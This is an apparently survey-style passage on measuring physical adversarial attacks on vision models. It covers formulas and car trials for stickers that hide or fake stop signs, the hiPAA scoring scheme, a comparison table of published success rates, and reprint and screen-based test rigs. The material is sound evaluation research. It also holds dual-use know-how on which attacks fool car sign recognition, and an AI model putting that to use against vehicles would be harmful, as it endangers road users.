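The Irvine team turned the idea into two formulas that estimate a system-level success rate from per-frame rates, so that other researchers can make the estimate without a car. Let $d$ be the distance at which the system can first detect a clean sign, $v$ the speed of the car, and $t$ how long the system must recognise a sign before storing it. The car travels $vt$ in that time, so its approach to the sign consists of $m=d/(vt)$ stretches, and the system has one chance to store the sign on each.

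A hiding attack must succeed on all $m$ stretches. If the stretches are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of the success rates on each. Published trials rarely report rates for stretches of exactly this length. They usually divide the approach into $n$ equal distance ranges and report a per-frame ASR, $f_i$, for each. Every range contains $m/n$ stretches, so its rate enters the product $m/n$ times:

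$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad \frac{m}{n}=\frac{d}{nvt}$$

(HA stands for hiding attack.) For a fake sign, the condition is reversed. The attack needs only one stretch on which the system stores the fake, so it fails only if it fails on all of them:

$$\text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

The study calls an attack with a fake sign an appearing attack (AA). Suppose a system can detect a sign from 60 metres and needs one second to store it, and the car travels at 15 metres per second. The car then covers four stretches of 15 metres as it approaches the sign. In this invented example, the hiding attack works well except close to the sign, and the fake sign works only at close range.

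| Distance to the sign | Hiding attack, per-frame ASR | Fake sign, per-frame ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 45–60 m | 95% | 5% |
| 30–45 m | 95% | 5% |
| 15–30 m | 95% | 5% |
| 0–15 m | 30% | 70% |
| Average over the approach | 79% | 21% |
| System-level rate, *t* = 1 second | 26% | 74% |
| System-level rate, *t* = 0.5 seconds | 7% | 93% |

For *t* = 1 second, the system-level rate of the hiding attack is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.26. Halving *t* doubles the number of stretches and squares this product. The fake sign is far more effective at system level, although the hiding attack's per-frame average is almost four times as high. Even with identical per-frame rates, the fake sign's system-level rate is always at least as high by these formulas, because the fake sign needs to succeed in only one stretch, while the hiding attack must succeed in all of them. With five stretches and a per-frame rate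 of 50% on each, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and the fake sign in 97%.

Both formulas assume that the stretches are independent, which may not hold for the cars, because neighbouring frames in a drive-by video tend to give the same result. If an attack works well throughout some approaches and poorly throughout others, the true system-level rate is higher than SysHA for hiding a sign and lower than SysAA for a fake sign. On the rooftop, the three drives gave the same result in all 30 combinations. An estimate of 45%, for example, may therefore come from a mix of cars on which the attack nearly always works and cars on which it nearly never does.

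### Published attacks under the new measure

To apply the formulas, the Irvine team printed the attacks on stop signs and measured per-frame rates outdoors from 0 to 30 metres. This table gives the white-box results, in which each attack was tested on the detector it was designed for.

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
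| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Per-frame average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| System-level rate (SysHA) | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

FTE works well at close range and quite well far away, but it hides the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The detector would nearly always find the sign at that distance, and a car with sign memory would then remember it.

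The system-level rates are less precise than they look. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows $t$, the time a system needs to store a sign, and the parking test showed only that one second is enough. The team therefore averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. For SIB at 30 miles per hour, the formula gives 70% if $t$ is 1 second and 3% if it is 0.1 seconds. The published 45.1% depends mainly on the range of times the team chose.

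The team also tested how the attacks transfer to six other research detectors. Those results help explain the gap in success rates between the original papers and the tests on cars. The last column of the table below includes only the cars' stop sign functions, because all the detector tests used stop signs.

| Attack | Original paper, transfer | Six detectors, per frame | Six detectors, SysHA | Two cars, stop sign drives |
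|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 25% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 25% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 16.7% |

Counting approaches instead of frames, with the same photographs and detectors, lowers the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%. Much of the apparent gap between research models and cars therefore comes from the choice of measure. The cars' average of 16.7% is close to the SysHA prediction, but this is weak support for the formula because the average comes from 12 combinations on two cars, one of which has no sign memory. The transfer rates in the original papers predicted these results poorly. They rank FTE far above the other attacks, but it came last by a small margin on the six detectors and never worked on the cars.

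### Fake signs

SIB has a hiding version and a fake-sign version. In the white-box test, hiding had the higher per-frame success rate (87.1% against 29.1%), but the fake sign had the higher system-level rate (87.6% against 45.1%). In the transfer test, the system-level rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for the fake sign. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said in a statement from UC Irvine (2025) that sign memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

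A later test on cars, reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covered only fake signs. Two members of the team also worked on the rooftop study, so this is not an independent check. The team used an image generator to make posters meant to look like logos or street art to people but be detected as a particular sign by a car. They drove past the posters in two unnamed production cars, ten times for each placement and sign type, while a passenger watched the displays for a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The fake sign appeared in 97% of drives.

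That is much higher than the rate for hiding attacks, as the memory explanation predicts. But the fake speed limit may have needed little help from sign memory, because it already succeeded in 97% to 99% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night on the research detector used to make the posters. A poster with a low per-frame rate would be a better test, such as the team's fake stop sign at night, which succeeded in 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues expect sign memory to raise that to 100%, but they did not try the fake stop sign on the cars.

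They also don't mention using an ordinary poster as a control in their account of the drives. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the team's altered images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Some of the posters may therefore still look a little like the sign they imitate, in which case a car that reports that sign is making a mistake some people would make too.

A sign shown on the car's display does not necessarily change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues tested fake stop signs in a driving simulator, running each ten times from random starting positions. The simulated car stopped every time for their own poster but never for SIB or two versions of another earlier attack, which they attribute to the short range of those attacks. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised the SIB poster only from about 15 metres. SysAA counts a fake sign as a full success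 even if the system stores it only in the last few metres, when it is too late to brake. Conversely, the hiding formula counts an attack as a failure even if the car recognises the stop sign only five metres away, which leaves the driver about 0.4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work on complete driving systems, in which attacks that caused over 70% of detections to fail could still have no effect once tracking, planning and control were included.

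### Closed systems and transferred attacks

When a car displays no sign, an outsider cannot tell whether it failed to find the sign, mislabelled it, or rejected an uncertain result. A sign classifier's per-frame attack success rate (ASR) measures only the labelling step, usually on images that have already been cropped. The rate could therefore be accurate for the classifier inside a car but still be a poor predictor of what the car displays.

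All the attacks on the cars were also transfer attacks. The 28 failed combinations show that stickers made for YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN rarely work on these systems. The tests did not measure how well stickers optimised on the car's own model would work, which only someone with inside access could make.

The car's low speed in the rooftop tests may have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. Over the last 30 metres, a system that needs one second to store a sign has about 13 chances to do so at 5 miles per hour, but only about two at 30 miles per hour. Under the Irvine team's formula, which assumes these chances are independent, an attack that works 90% of the time on each one-second stretch would hide the sign in 24% of approaches at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. The independence assumption probably exaggerates this difference, since consecutive views from a slow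 car are very similar. Even so, the 6.7% overall rate shouldn't be applied to normal traffic without a test at normal speed.

The rooftop test recorded only what the dashboard displayed, so it did not show whether the car would brake suddenly or speed, as UC Irvine's statement warns. The manufacturers are better able to find out, since they can record the system's output for every frame and trace its effect on the brakes. The Irvine team reported the two successful attacks to the maker of Car 2 and agreed with the companies not to identify the cars. Neither the study nor the university's statement quotes a reply from the companies.

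## Combining published rates in one table

To find out whether stickers on a stop sign work better than a 3D-printed turtle or a projected pattern, a reader has to combine results from separate studies. Wei and colleagues note that earlier surveys mostly list and categorise attacks without comparing their performance. One example is *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), which covers 69 methods by their count. The November 2024 version of their own survey, the fullest comparison so far, covers 86 methods and scores attacks on a common scale.

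Researchers give two reasons why comparisons of success rates between physical attacks are rare. Repeating another team's physical trial is expensive, and the prints, fabrics and outdoor conditions never quite match. Teams also have different aims, since some try to maximise the success rate while others want a pattern that people won't notice.

### The hiPAA score

The scale is called hiPAA, short for "hexagonal indicator of Physical Adversarial Attack". It is a weighted sum of six scores between 0 and 1:

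$$\text{hiPAA}=0.3\,\text{Eff}+0.2\,\text{Rob}+0.2\,\text{Ste}+0.1\,\text{Aes}+0.1\,\text{Pra}+0.1\,\text{Eco}$$

| Component | Weight | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (Eff) | 0.3 | Accuracy figures from the original paper |
| Robustness (Rob) | 0.2 | How many of six conditions the attack takes into account |
| Stealthiness (Ste) | 0.2 | Ratings by 30 people |
| Aesthetics (Aes) | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people |
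| Practicability (Pra) | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people |
| Economics (Eco) | 0.1 | Published costs, or an estimate where a paper gives none |

Effectiveness is the relative accuracy loss, so it is the only component that measures how often the classifier fails. The toaster patch by Brown and colleagues, which the survey calls AdvPatch, gets 1.00 for effectiveness, and its total is

$$0.3(1.00)+0.2(0.67)+0.2(0.24)+0.1(0.21+0.61+0.99)=0.663$$

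This matches the published 0.66. The other 23 totals for attacks on general image classifiers also follow from their components. The next table shows ten of the 24 totals.

| Attack | Means | Eff | Rob | Ste | Aes | Pra | Eco | hiPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Printed patch | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| CPAttack | Printed patch | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
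| SPAA | Projector | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| EOT | 3D-printed object | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3DAttack | Rendered object | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ViewFool | Choice of viewpoint | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| AdvLB | Laser beam | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| AdvACO+ | Printed patch | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
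| Phy-FGSM | Printed image | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| DAPatch | Printed patch | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The ranking by total score differs greatly from the ranking by effectiveness. The three attacks with an effectiveness of 1.00, AdvPatch, SPAA and CPAttack, rank joint 15th, 18th and joint 20th out of 24 by total score. AdvACO+ shares first place by total score but ranks 18th by effectiveness.

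For example, AdvACO+ ranks above CPAttack even though CPAttack is more effective. CPAttack scores 0.08 points higher on effectiveness, but 0.13 lower on both robustness and stealthiness and about 0.06 lower on aesthetics. If AdvACO+ had never fooled a classifier but kept its other scores, it would still rank higher, because its other five components add up to 0.59 points and CPAttack's total is 0.57.

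The top of the ranking is also sensitive to the weights. If effectiveness counted for 0.4 instead of 0.3, with the other weights reduced in proportion, EOT would take first place and AdvACO+ would fall to fourth. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed set of weights suits every purpose, since effectiveness may matter most in a laboratory, while stealthiness and cost may matter more in the real world. They suggest that future versions let users set the weights.

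The stealthiness ratings may also depend on which images of the attacks the participants saw. SPAA has the lowest score of the 24, even though it includes a step meant to make its projected pattern less visible.

### Robustness counts conditions, not successes

The "robustness" score counts how many of six variables were "considered": changes in model, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation. It doesn't measure whether an attack keeps working when these conditions change. Each variable adds about 0.17, so CPAttack's score of 0.17 means that one was considered, and AdvACO+'s 0.83 means that five were.

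Under this rule, an attack could be tested in five conditions, fail in all of them and still score 0.83. GRAPHITE is not among the 24, but a trial like it would get the tick for lighting, even though one of GRAPHITE's three attacks failed in every outdoor photograph. An attack that works in any light gets no tick if nobody tested it in different lighting. Wei and colleagues write that CPAttack "neglects robustness", which is a fair description of the study but does not show that the patch stops working when the camera moves.

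The score also does not separate physical tests from digital ones. AdvPatch has four ticks, but its designers varied the patch's size, rotation and position on a computer and reported no counted physical trials of the printed patch under any condition.

A better robustness score would use the success rates themselves. It could be, for example, the lowest rate across the tested conditions or the share of conditions in which the rate stays above a threshold. But few papers publish rates for each condition, which may be why the survey counts conditions instead.

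### Tracing five effectiveness scores

Wei and colleagues took accuracy figures from each paper, and they warn that the papers use different metrics and experimental set-ups. They say dividing by clean accuracy reduces the problem, but readers should still treat the scores with caution. The division corrects only for differences in clean accuracy, not for an easier camera angle, a larger patch or a test done without a camera. The survey table does not give the source figure for each score, so readers have to work it out from the original papers.

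AdvPatch, a targeted attack that Brown and colleagues ran on ImageNet classifiers, has a score of 1.00. They report their digital results only as curves and don't give a pair of accuracies, with and without the patch, that would produce this score. It may come from the upper end of a curve or from their photograph of the banana, which would be a single trial.

The survey gives a score of 0.50 to **Phy-FGSM**, its name for the fast method of Kurakin and colleagues, an untargeted attack on Inception v3 with ImageNet pictures. No setting in their photographic tests gives 0.50. At ε = 16, for example, the relative accuracy loss is 0.54 for random images and 0.94 for prefiltered ones. But in a digital test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the fast method reduced accuracy "by a factor of two", which would give 0.50. The survey's score therefore probably comes from unprinted images.

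Phy-FGSM's rank depends on which effectiveness figure is used. With 0.54, its total would be 0.59 and it would stay in 19th place, while with 0.94 its total would be 0.71 and it would rise to joint tenth. Both figures come from the same paper and were obtained with the same printer and phone.

**EOT, 0.99.** Athalye and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, but with targeted attacks. In their simulation with flat ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 0.9%, which gives

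$$1-\frac{0.9}{70.0}=0.987$$

This rounds to the survey's 0.99. The printed objects give 0.98 for the turtle and 0.90 for the baseball, so the simulated and physical figures are fairly close. The definition of success makes a bigger difference. Relative accuracy loss counts every wrong label, but the average targeted ASR for the two objects was 70.5%. Using that figure instead would lower EOT's total from 0.80 to 0.72.

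**AdvLB** has a score of 0.88. The published success rates for this laser attack are 95.1% in a digital test on part of ImageNet, 100% indoors and 77.43% outdoors. The score may be the mean of the two physical rates, 88.7%, with the last digit cut off instead of rounded. That is the closest match, but it is a guess. If it is right, this score describes physical trials, unlike the scores for Phy-FGSM and EOT, and the gap of more than 22 points between the indoor and outdoor rates is not visible in the average.

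DAPatch, introduced in *Shape Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), optimises a patch's shape together with its pattern. The paper reports tests on ImageNet and GTSRB with several networks, and its appendix lists white-box results for different patch areas. The survey gives DAPatch a single score of 0.44, which must be either a selection from these results or some kind of average, but the survey doesn't say which. When the RFLA team reran the attack digitally on six ImageNet networks, its average untargeted ASR was 71.9%.

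The survey lists the goal of all five attacks as "misclassification", so its table does not show which were targeted. 3DAttack shares third place, but it changes the properties of objects in a renderer and has no manufactured object. PTAttack, a projector attack, has an effectiveness of 0.78 but was only validated on CIFAR-10, according to the survey.

Wei and colleagues observe that attack performance has not steadily improved, and they partly blame the lack of a common evaluation framework. The scores cannot really show whether attacks are getting better or worse. A later attack may score lower because its designers chose a smaller patch or a harder test.

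### Eleven results side by side

An alternative is to leave the rates as published and show the test conditions beside them. The table below does this for eleven results. The first two come from Kurakin et al. and Athalye et al., the RP2 field trials from Eykholt et al., GRAPHITE from Feng et al., GhostImage from Man et al., and ImageNet-Patch from Pintor et al. The AdvScene figures come from its developers, and the last row comes from the Irvine team's rooftop test. A dash marks a missing figure, usually one that the study doesn't report for that trial.

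| Attack | Dataset | Model and clean accuracy | Attacker's knowledge | Goal | Physical or simulated | Viewing conditions | Objects; photographs | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, ε = 16 | ImageNet | Inception v3, 79.8% | White-box | Untargeted | Physical | Straight ahead, indoors | 102 printed images; up to 102 | Usable photographs | 63.6% |
| EOT turtle | ImageNet | Inception v3, 100% | White-box | Targeted | Physical | From all around | 1; 100 | All photographs | 82% |
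| RP2 art stickers, stationary | GTSRB, modified | GTSRB-CNN, 99.4% | White-box | Targeted | Physical | 5–40 ft, 0–60° | 1 sign; 15 | Positions correct when clean | 80% |
| RP2 art stickers, drive-by | GTSRB, modified | GTSRB-CNN, – | White-box | Targeted | Physical | From 250 ft, up to 20 mph | 1 sign; – | Every tenth frame | 87.5% |
| GRAPHITE, Speed Limit 30 | GTSRB | Same design as GTSRB-CNN, at least 95.7% | Output labels only | Targeted | Physical | 14 positions, outdoors | 1 sign; 70 | All photographs | 100% |
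| GRAPHITE, Turn Left Ahead | GTSRB | Same design as GTSRB-CNN, at least 95.7% | Output labels only | Targeted | Physical | 14 positions, outdoors | 1 sign; 70 | All photographs | 0% |
| GhostImage, 3 × 3 pattern | ImageNet | ImageNet classifier, – | White-box | Untargeted | Physical | Pictures on a monitor | 6 pictures; 60 | All trials | 100% |
| ImageNet-Patch | ImageNet | GoogLeNet, 69.7% | Transfer | Targeted | Simulated | Rotation up to 22.5°, shifts | 5,000 images; 50,000 patched files | All patched files | 9.0% |
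| AdvScene patches, printed | – | Vision transformer, – | White-box | Targeted | Physical | Under 1 m to over 3 m, frontal to steep | 7; – | All photographs | 45.3% |
| AdvScene patches, rendered | – | Vision transformer, – | White-box | Targeted | Simulated | Same positions as the photographs | 7; – | All renders | 46.0% |
| RP2, SIB and FTE on cars | Undisclosed | 5 functions in 4 cars, 15 of 15 drives | Transfer | Hide the sign | Physical | Sunny rooftop, from about 50 m, 5 mph | 6 sticker sets; 90 drives | All drives | 6.7% |

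The clean accuracy is the figure from the trial itself where one exists. For GTSRB-CNN, it comes from 181 photographs of clean stop signs.

### Which rows can be compared

The two GRAPHITE rows are the most directly comparable because they share the same team, sign, network and positions, and both use photographs taken outdoors. The difference between 100% and 0% therefore comes from the stickers, including how well their colours printed and how they looked in sunlight.

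The two RP2 rows use the same stickers and network, so comparing them shows how the rate changes with the method of filming, but does not isolate the effect of motion. The two AdvScene rows can also be compared, but only as overall rates.

The most comparable results from different studies are those for stationary RP2 and GRAPHITE's Speed Limit 30 attack. Both are targeted attacks on a real stop sign, both networks have the same design, and GRAPHITE uses all but one of the RP2 positions. Removing that position from the RP2 result would change its rate from 80% to 86% if RP2's one failure at 5 feet happened there, or to 79% if it didn't.

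Even this pair does not show which method is better. The confidence intervals overlap, and the two trials were run under different lighting. GRAPHITE's own rate ranged from 100% to 0% depending on the target, so a gap of 14 to 21 points between two studies could easily come from their choice of target.

The rates for the fast method (63.6%) and GhostImage (100%) are also not directly comparable, although both made untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers and used a real camera. The difference is not enough to conclude that a projected pattern works better than a faint printed one, because the classifier also mislabelled 20.2% of the clean printed images, and the corresponding figure for GhostImage's six pictures is unknown.

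The turtle and ImageNet-Patch are both targeted attacks, with success rates of 82% and 9.0%. They differ in the attacker's knowledge, the network and the area covered, which is the whole object for the turtle and 5% of the image for the patches. The gap between their rates also depends on what counts as success. If any wrong label counted, the rates would be 98% for the turtle and 53.1% for the patches on GoogLeNet, and the gap would shrink from 73 points to 45. GoogLeNet's errors on clean images would account for 30.3 points of the patches' rate.

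The car result is not directly comparable with the other rates because each trial is a whole drive. Converting it to a rate per photograph requires assumptions about how the car combines frames.

### Why there is no average

The simple mean of the eleven rates is 56%, but it depends on which attacks the table lists. Replacing GRAPHITE's "Turn Left Ahead" attack with its "Pedestrians" attack, which always succeeded outdoors, would raise the mean to 65%.

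Weighting by sample size, as medical meta-analyses often do in some form, makes things worse. The weighted average of the eight rows with a known number of trials is about 9.5%, because ImageNet-Patch contributes 50,000 of the roughly 50,500 trials. Its trials consisted of pasting ten patches into image files and running one network on them.

An average of published success rates is a meaningful estimate only if the results are samples from a common population. Defining that population would require specifying which objects, cameras, attackers and classifiers it includes, and in what proportions. The published studies are not a random sample of any such population, since each team chose an attack it expected to work and a test it could carry out. Averaging rates from different protocols is not meaningful, though an average over objects or classifiers would be if enough results used the same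 protocol.

As part of the solution, Wei and colleagues ask researchers to publish the material, size and manufacturing process of whatever carries the attack, along with the lighting, background and shooting distance, ideally in a standard template. This would fill most of the dashes in the table above, but the conditions would still differ between papers, so someone would also need to test several attacks in the same setting.

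### Reprinting earlier adversarial clothing

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, did this for clothes meant to hide people from person detectors. He printed three published patterns on shirts and filmed one person wearing each, using a phone two metres away at chest height. The wearer turned about 20° to each side. Each video lasted about six seconds and gave roughly 200 frames. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector found no person with a confidence of at least 40%.

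All three shirts failed against all three detectors in every frame. The table compares these results with the approximate physical success rates that Niederhut lists from the original papers.

| Pattern | YOLOv2: original / reprint | YOLOv3: original / reprint | Faster R-CNN: original / reprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt | 63% / 0% | – / 0% | 52% / 0% |
| Invisibility Cloak, shirt | 50% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
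| InvisibiliTee | – / 0% | – / 0% | – / 0% |

Only three of the nine zeros contradict a published physical rate. Two agree with the original paper, and the other four have no physical rate to compare with. InvisibiliTee, for example, tested its pattern only in simulation.

Niederhut also printed two patterns of his own, which succeeded in 89% and 100% of frames on the detectors he had optimised them for. A control shirt with a checkerboard pattern never succeeded. These results show that the test setup did not make every attack fail or every shirt hide its wearer.

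Poor copies remain a possible explanation. Niederhut took screenshots of the patterns from PDFs of the papers, where the images may have been smaller than the originals. The T-shirt pattern also looked smaller on his shirt than in the original study. As evidence that small source images mattered, he points out that shrinking his video frames to a quarter of their width and height lowered his own pattern's success rate from 89% to 7%. But this shrinks the person and the background along with the pattern, so it differs from printing a pattern from a small image. He could have tested the explanation directly by printing a screenshot of his own pattern from a PDF.

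The 0% rates also hide some weaker effects. On Faster R-CNN, the average confidence was 0.98 for the checkerboard and 0.73 for the Invisibility Cloak. The cloak lowered the detector's confidence, but never below 40%. Niederhut reports the average confidence with each ASR for this reason.

Another of his experiments shows why a combined table should include the size of the attack, which the table of eleven results leaves out. He printed one pattern at 35 × 25 cm and again at 25 × 19 cm, a little over half the area. The success rate fell from 43% to 22%. He concludes that area is the main reason newer attacks have higher reported rates. His results do not fully support this, because a second pattern, optimised for small sizes, had a success rate of 0% at the larger size and 2% at the smaller. The first pattern did better at the small size than the second did at the large one, so how a pattern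 is optimised clearly matters too.

Much of this approach would carry over to image classifiers. A team could reprint several published attacks at a fixed size and photograph them with one camera, along with a plain sticker and an attack known to work. It should ask the original researchers for their files or use patterns published for printing. Brown and colleagues included a printable sticker in their paper and advised keeping it within 20° of upright. If the team couldn't reproduce the effect with that sticker, it would be harder to blame the failure on a shrunken figure.

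The specific 0% rates do not apply to classifiers. A person detector fails when its confidence drops below a threshold, while a classifier always outputs a label and fails when a wrong one scores highest. The same pattern could therefore affect the two very differently. Niederhut's test also had one wearer and one location, and its 200 frames per shirt came from a few seconds of video.

### A screen and cardboard figures

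*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, from November 2025, tests patches by showing them one after another on a flat screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure, in a laboratory with controlled light. Each patch appears at the same position, size and angle in front of the same figure. The screen removes the need to reprint every pattern, which is slow, and the cardboard figure avoids the small changes in how a person stands from one test to the next.

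They repeated this with six figures, at distances from 2 to 9 metres. They also moved the camera up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down. As controls, they used a blank black screen and a patch of random noise. The black screen serves the same purpose as a plain sticker, a control that most field trials on traffic signs lack.

The controls showed that the detector found the cardboard figures less reliably as the camera moved away, even without an adversarial patch. A raw ASR would have included some of those failures as attack successes. The trained patches generally had less effect at longer distances, but not consistently, and some results jumped sharply from one distance to the next. With only two or three test distances, researchers could easily have missed those jumps or given them too much weight.

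For each patch, the researchers average the highest detection score in each frame. They report this average instead of an ASR because they consider the usual success rates for video frames unsuitable for fair comparison. The average preserves small differences that a threshold would hide, but it does not show how often the detector fails. Suppose the threshold is 40%. A patch that always lowers the score to 50% never succeeds, while one that lowers it to 10% in half of the frames and leaves it at 90% in the others succeeds half the time. Both have an average of 50%. A study of classifiers could avoid losing this information by reporting the average score of the correct label together with the untargeted and targeted ASR.

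The paper also shows that a table can be incomplete even when the tests use a standard rig. The researchers ran physical transfer tests on other detectors but left out the results because they "were not good enough to be reported". In the digital tests, the patches had transferred well to some of those detectors. A table of published numbers would therefore include the digital transfer results but not the physical failures. If other teams also leave out poor physical results, published physical rates will be too high on average, whatever measure they use.

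The rig would need few changes to test classifiers. A team could replace the cardboard figure with a sign or a household object and mount a small screen where the patch would go. It could then test dozens of patches from each camera position without touching the tripod. This would work for comparing patterns of the same size, including the ten in ImageNet-Patch, but not for the turtle, a shadow or stickers scattered across a sign.

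Testing on a screen also skips the printing step. Screen colours differ from those of ink on paper, and a pattern may depend on colours that a screen shows well but a printer cannot reproduce. The researchers dropped the non-printability score from their optimisation because they did not need it for a screen. Their ranking of patches might therefore change in print. A screen test would also miss the loss of colour that Shrestha and colleagues measured in their printed chart.

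Printed patches and screens also differ in how they are lit. Paper reflects the light that falls on it, so a printed patch gets darker in shade along with the object behind it. A screen produces its own light and stays bright, so it could not have reproduced GRAPHITE's failure in sunlight. Screens can also change colour when viewed from the side, and their pixel grid can interfere with the camera's and create stripes in the photograph. Some of the effects at steep angles may therefore come from the display.

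Morgulis and colleagues tested their speed limit signs on a television before printing them, but they tested the prints on a different model, the one in the car, so their results do not show the effect of the screen alone. To measure that effect, a team could print a few patches that had worked well on the screen and a few that had worked badly, then photograph the prints in the same positions and run the same classifier on the photographs. If the patches ranked in the same order, the team could use the screen to rank the rest, but it would still need prints to measure physical success rates.
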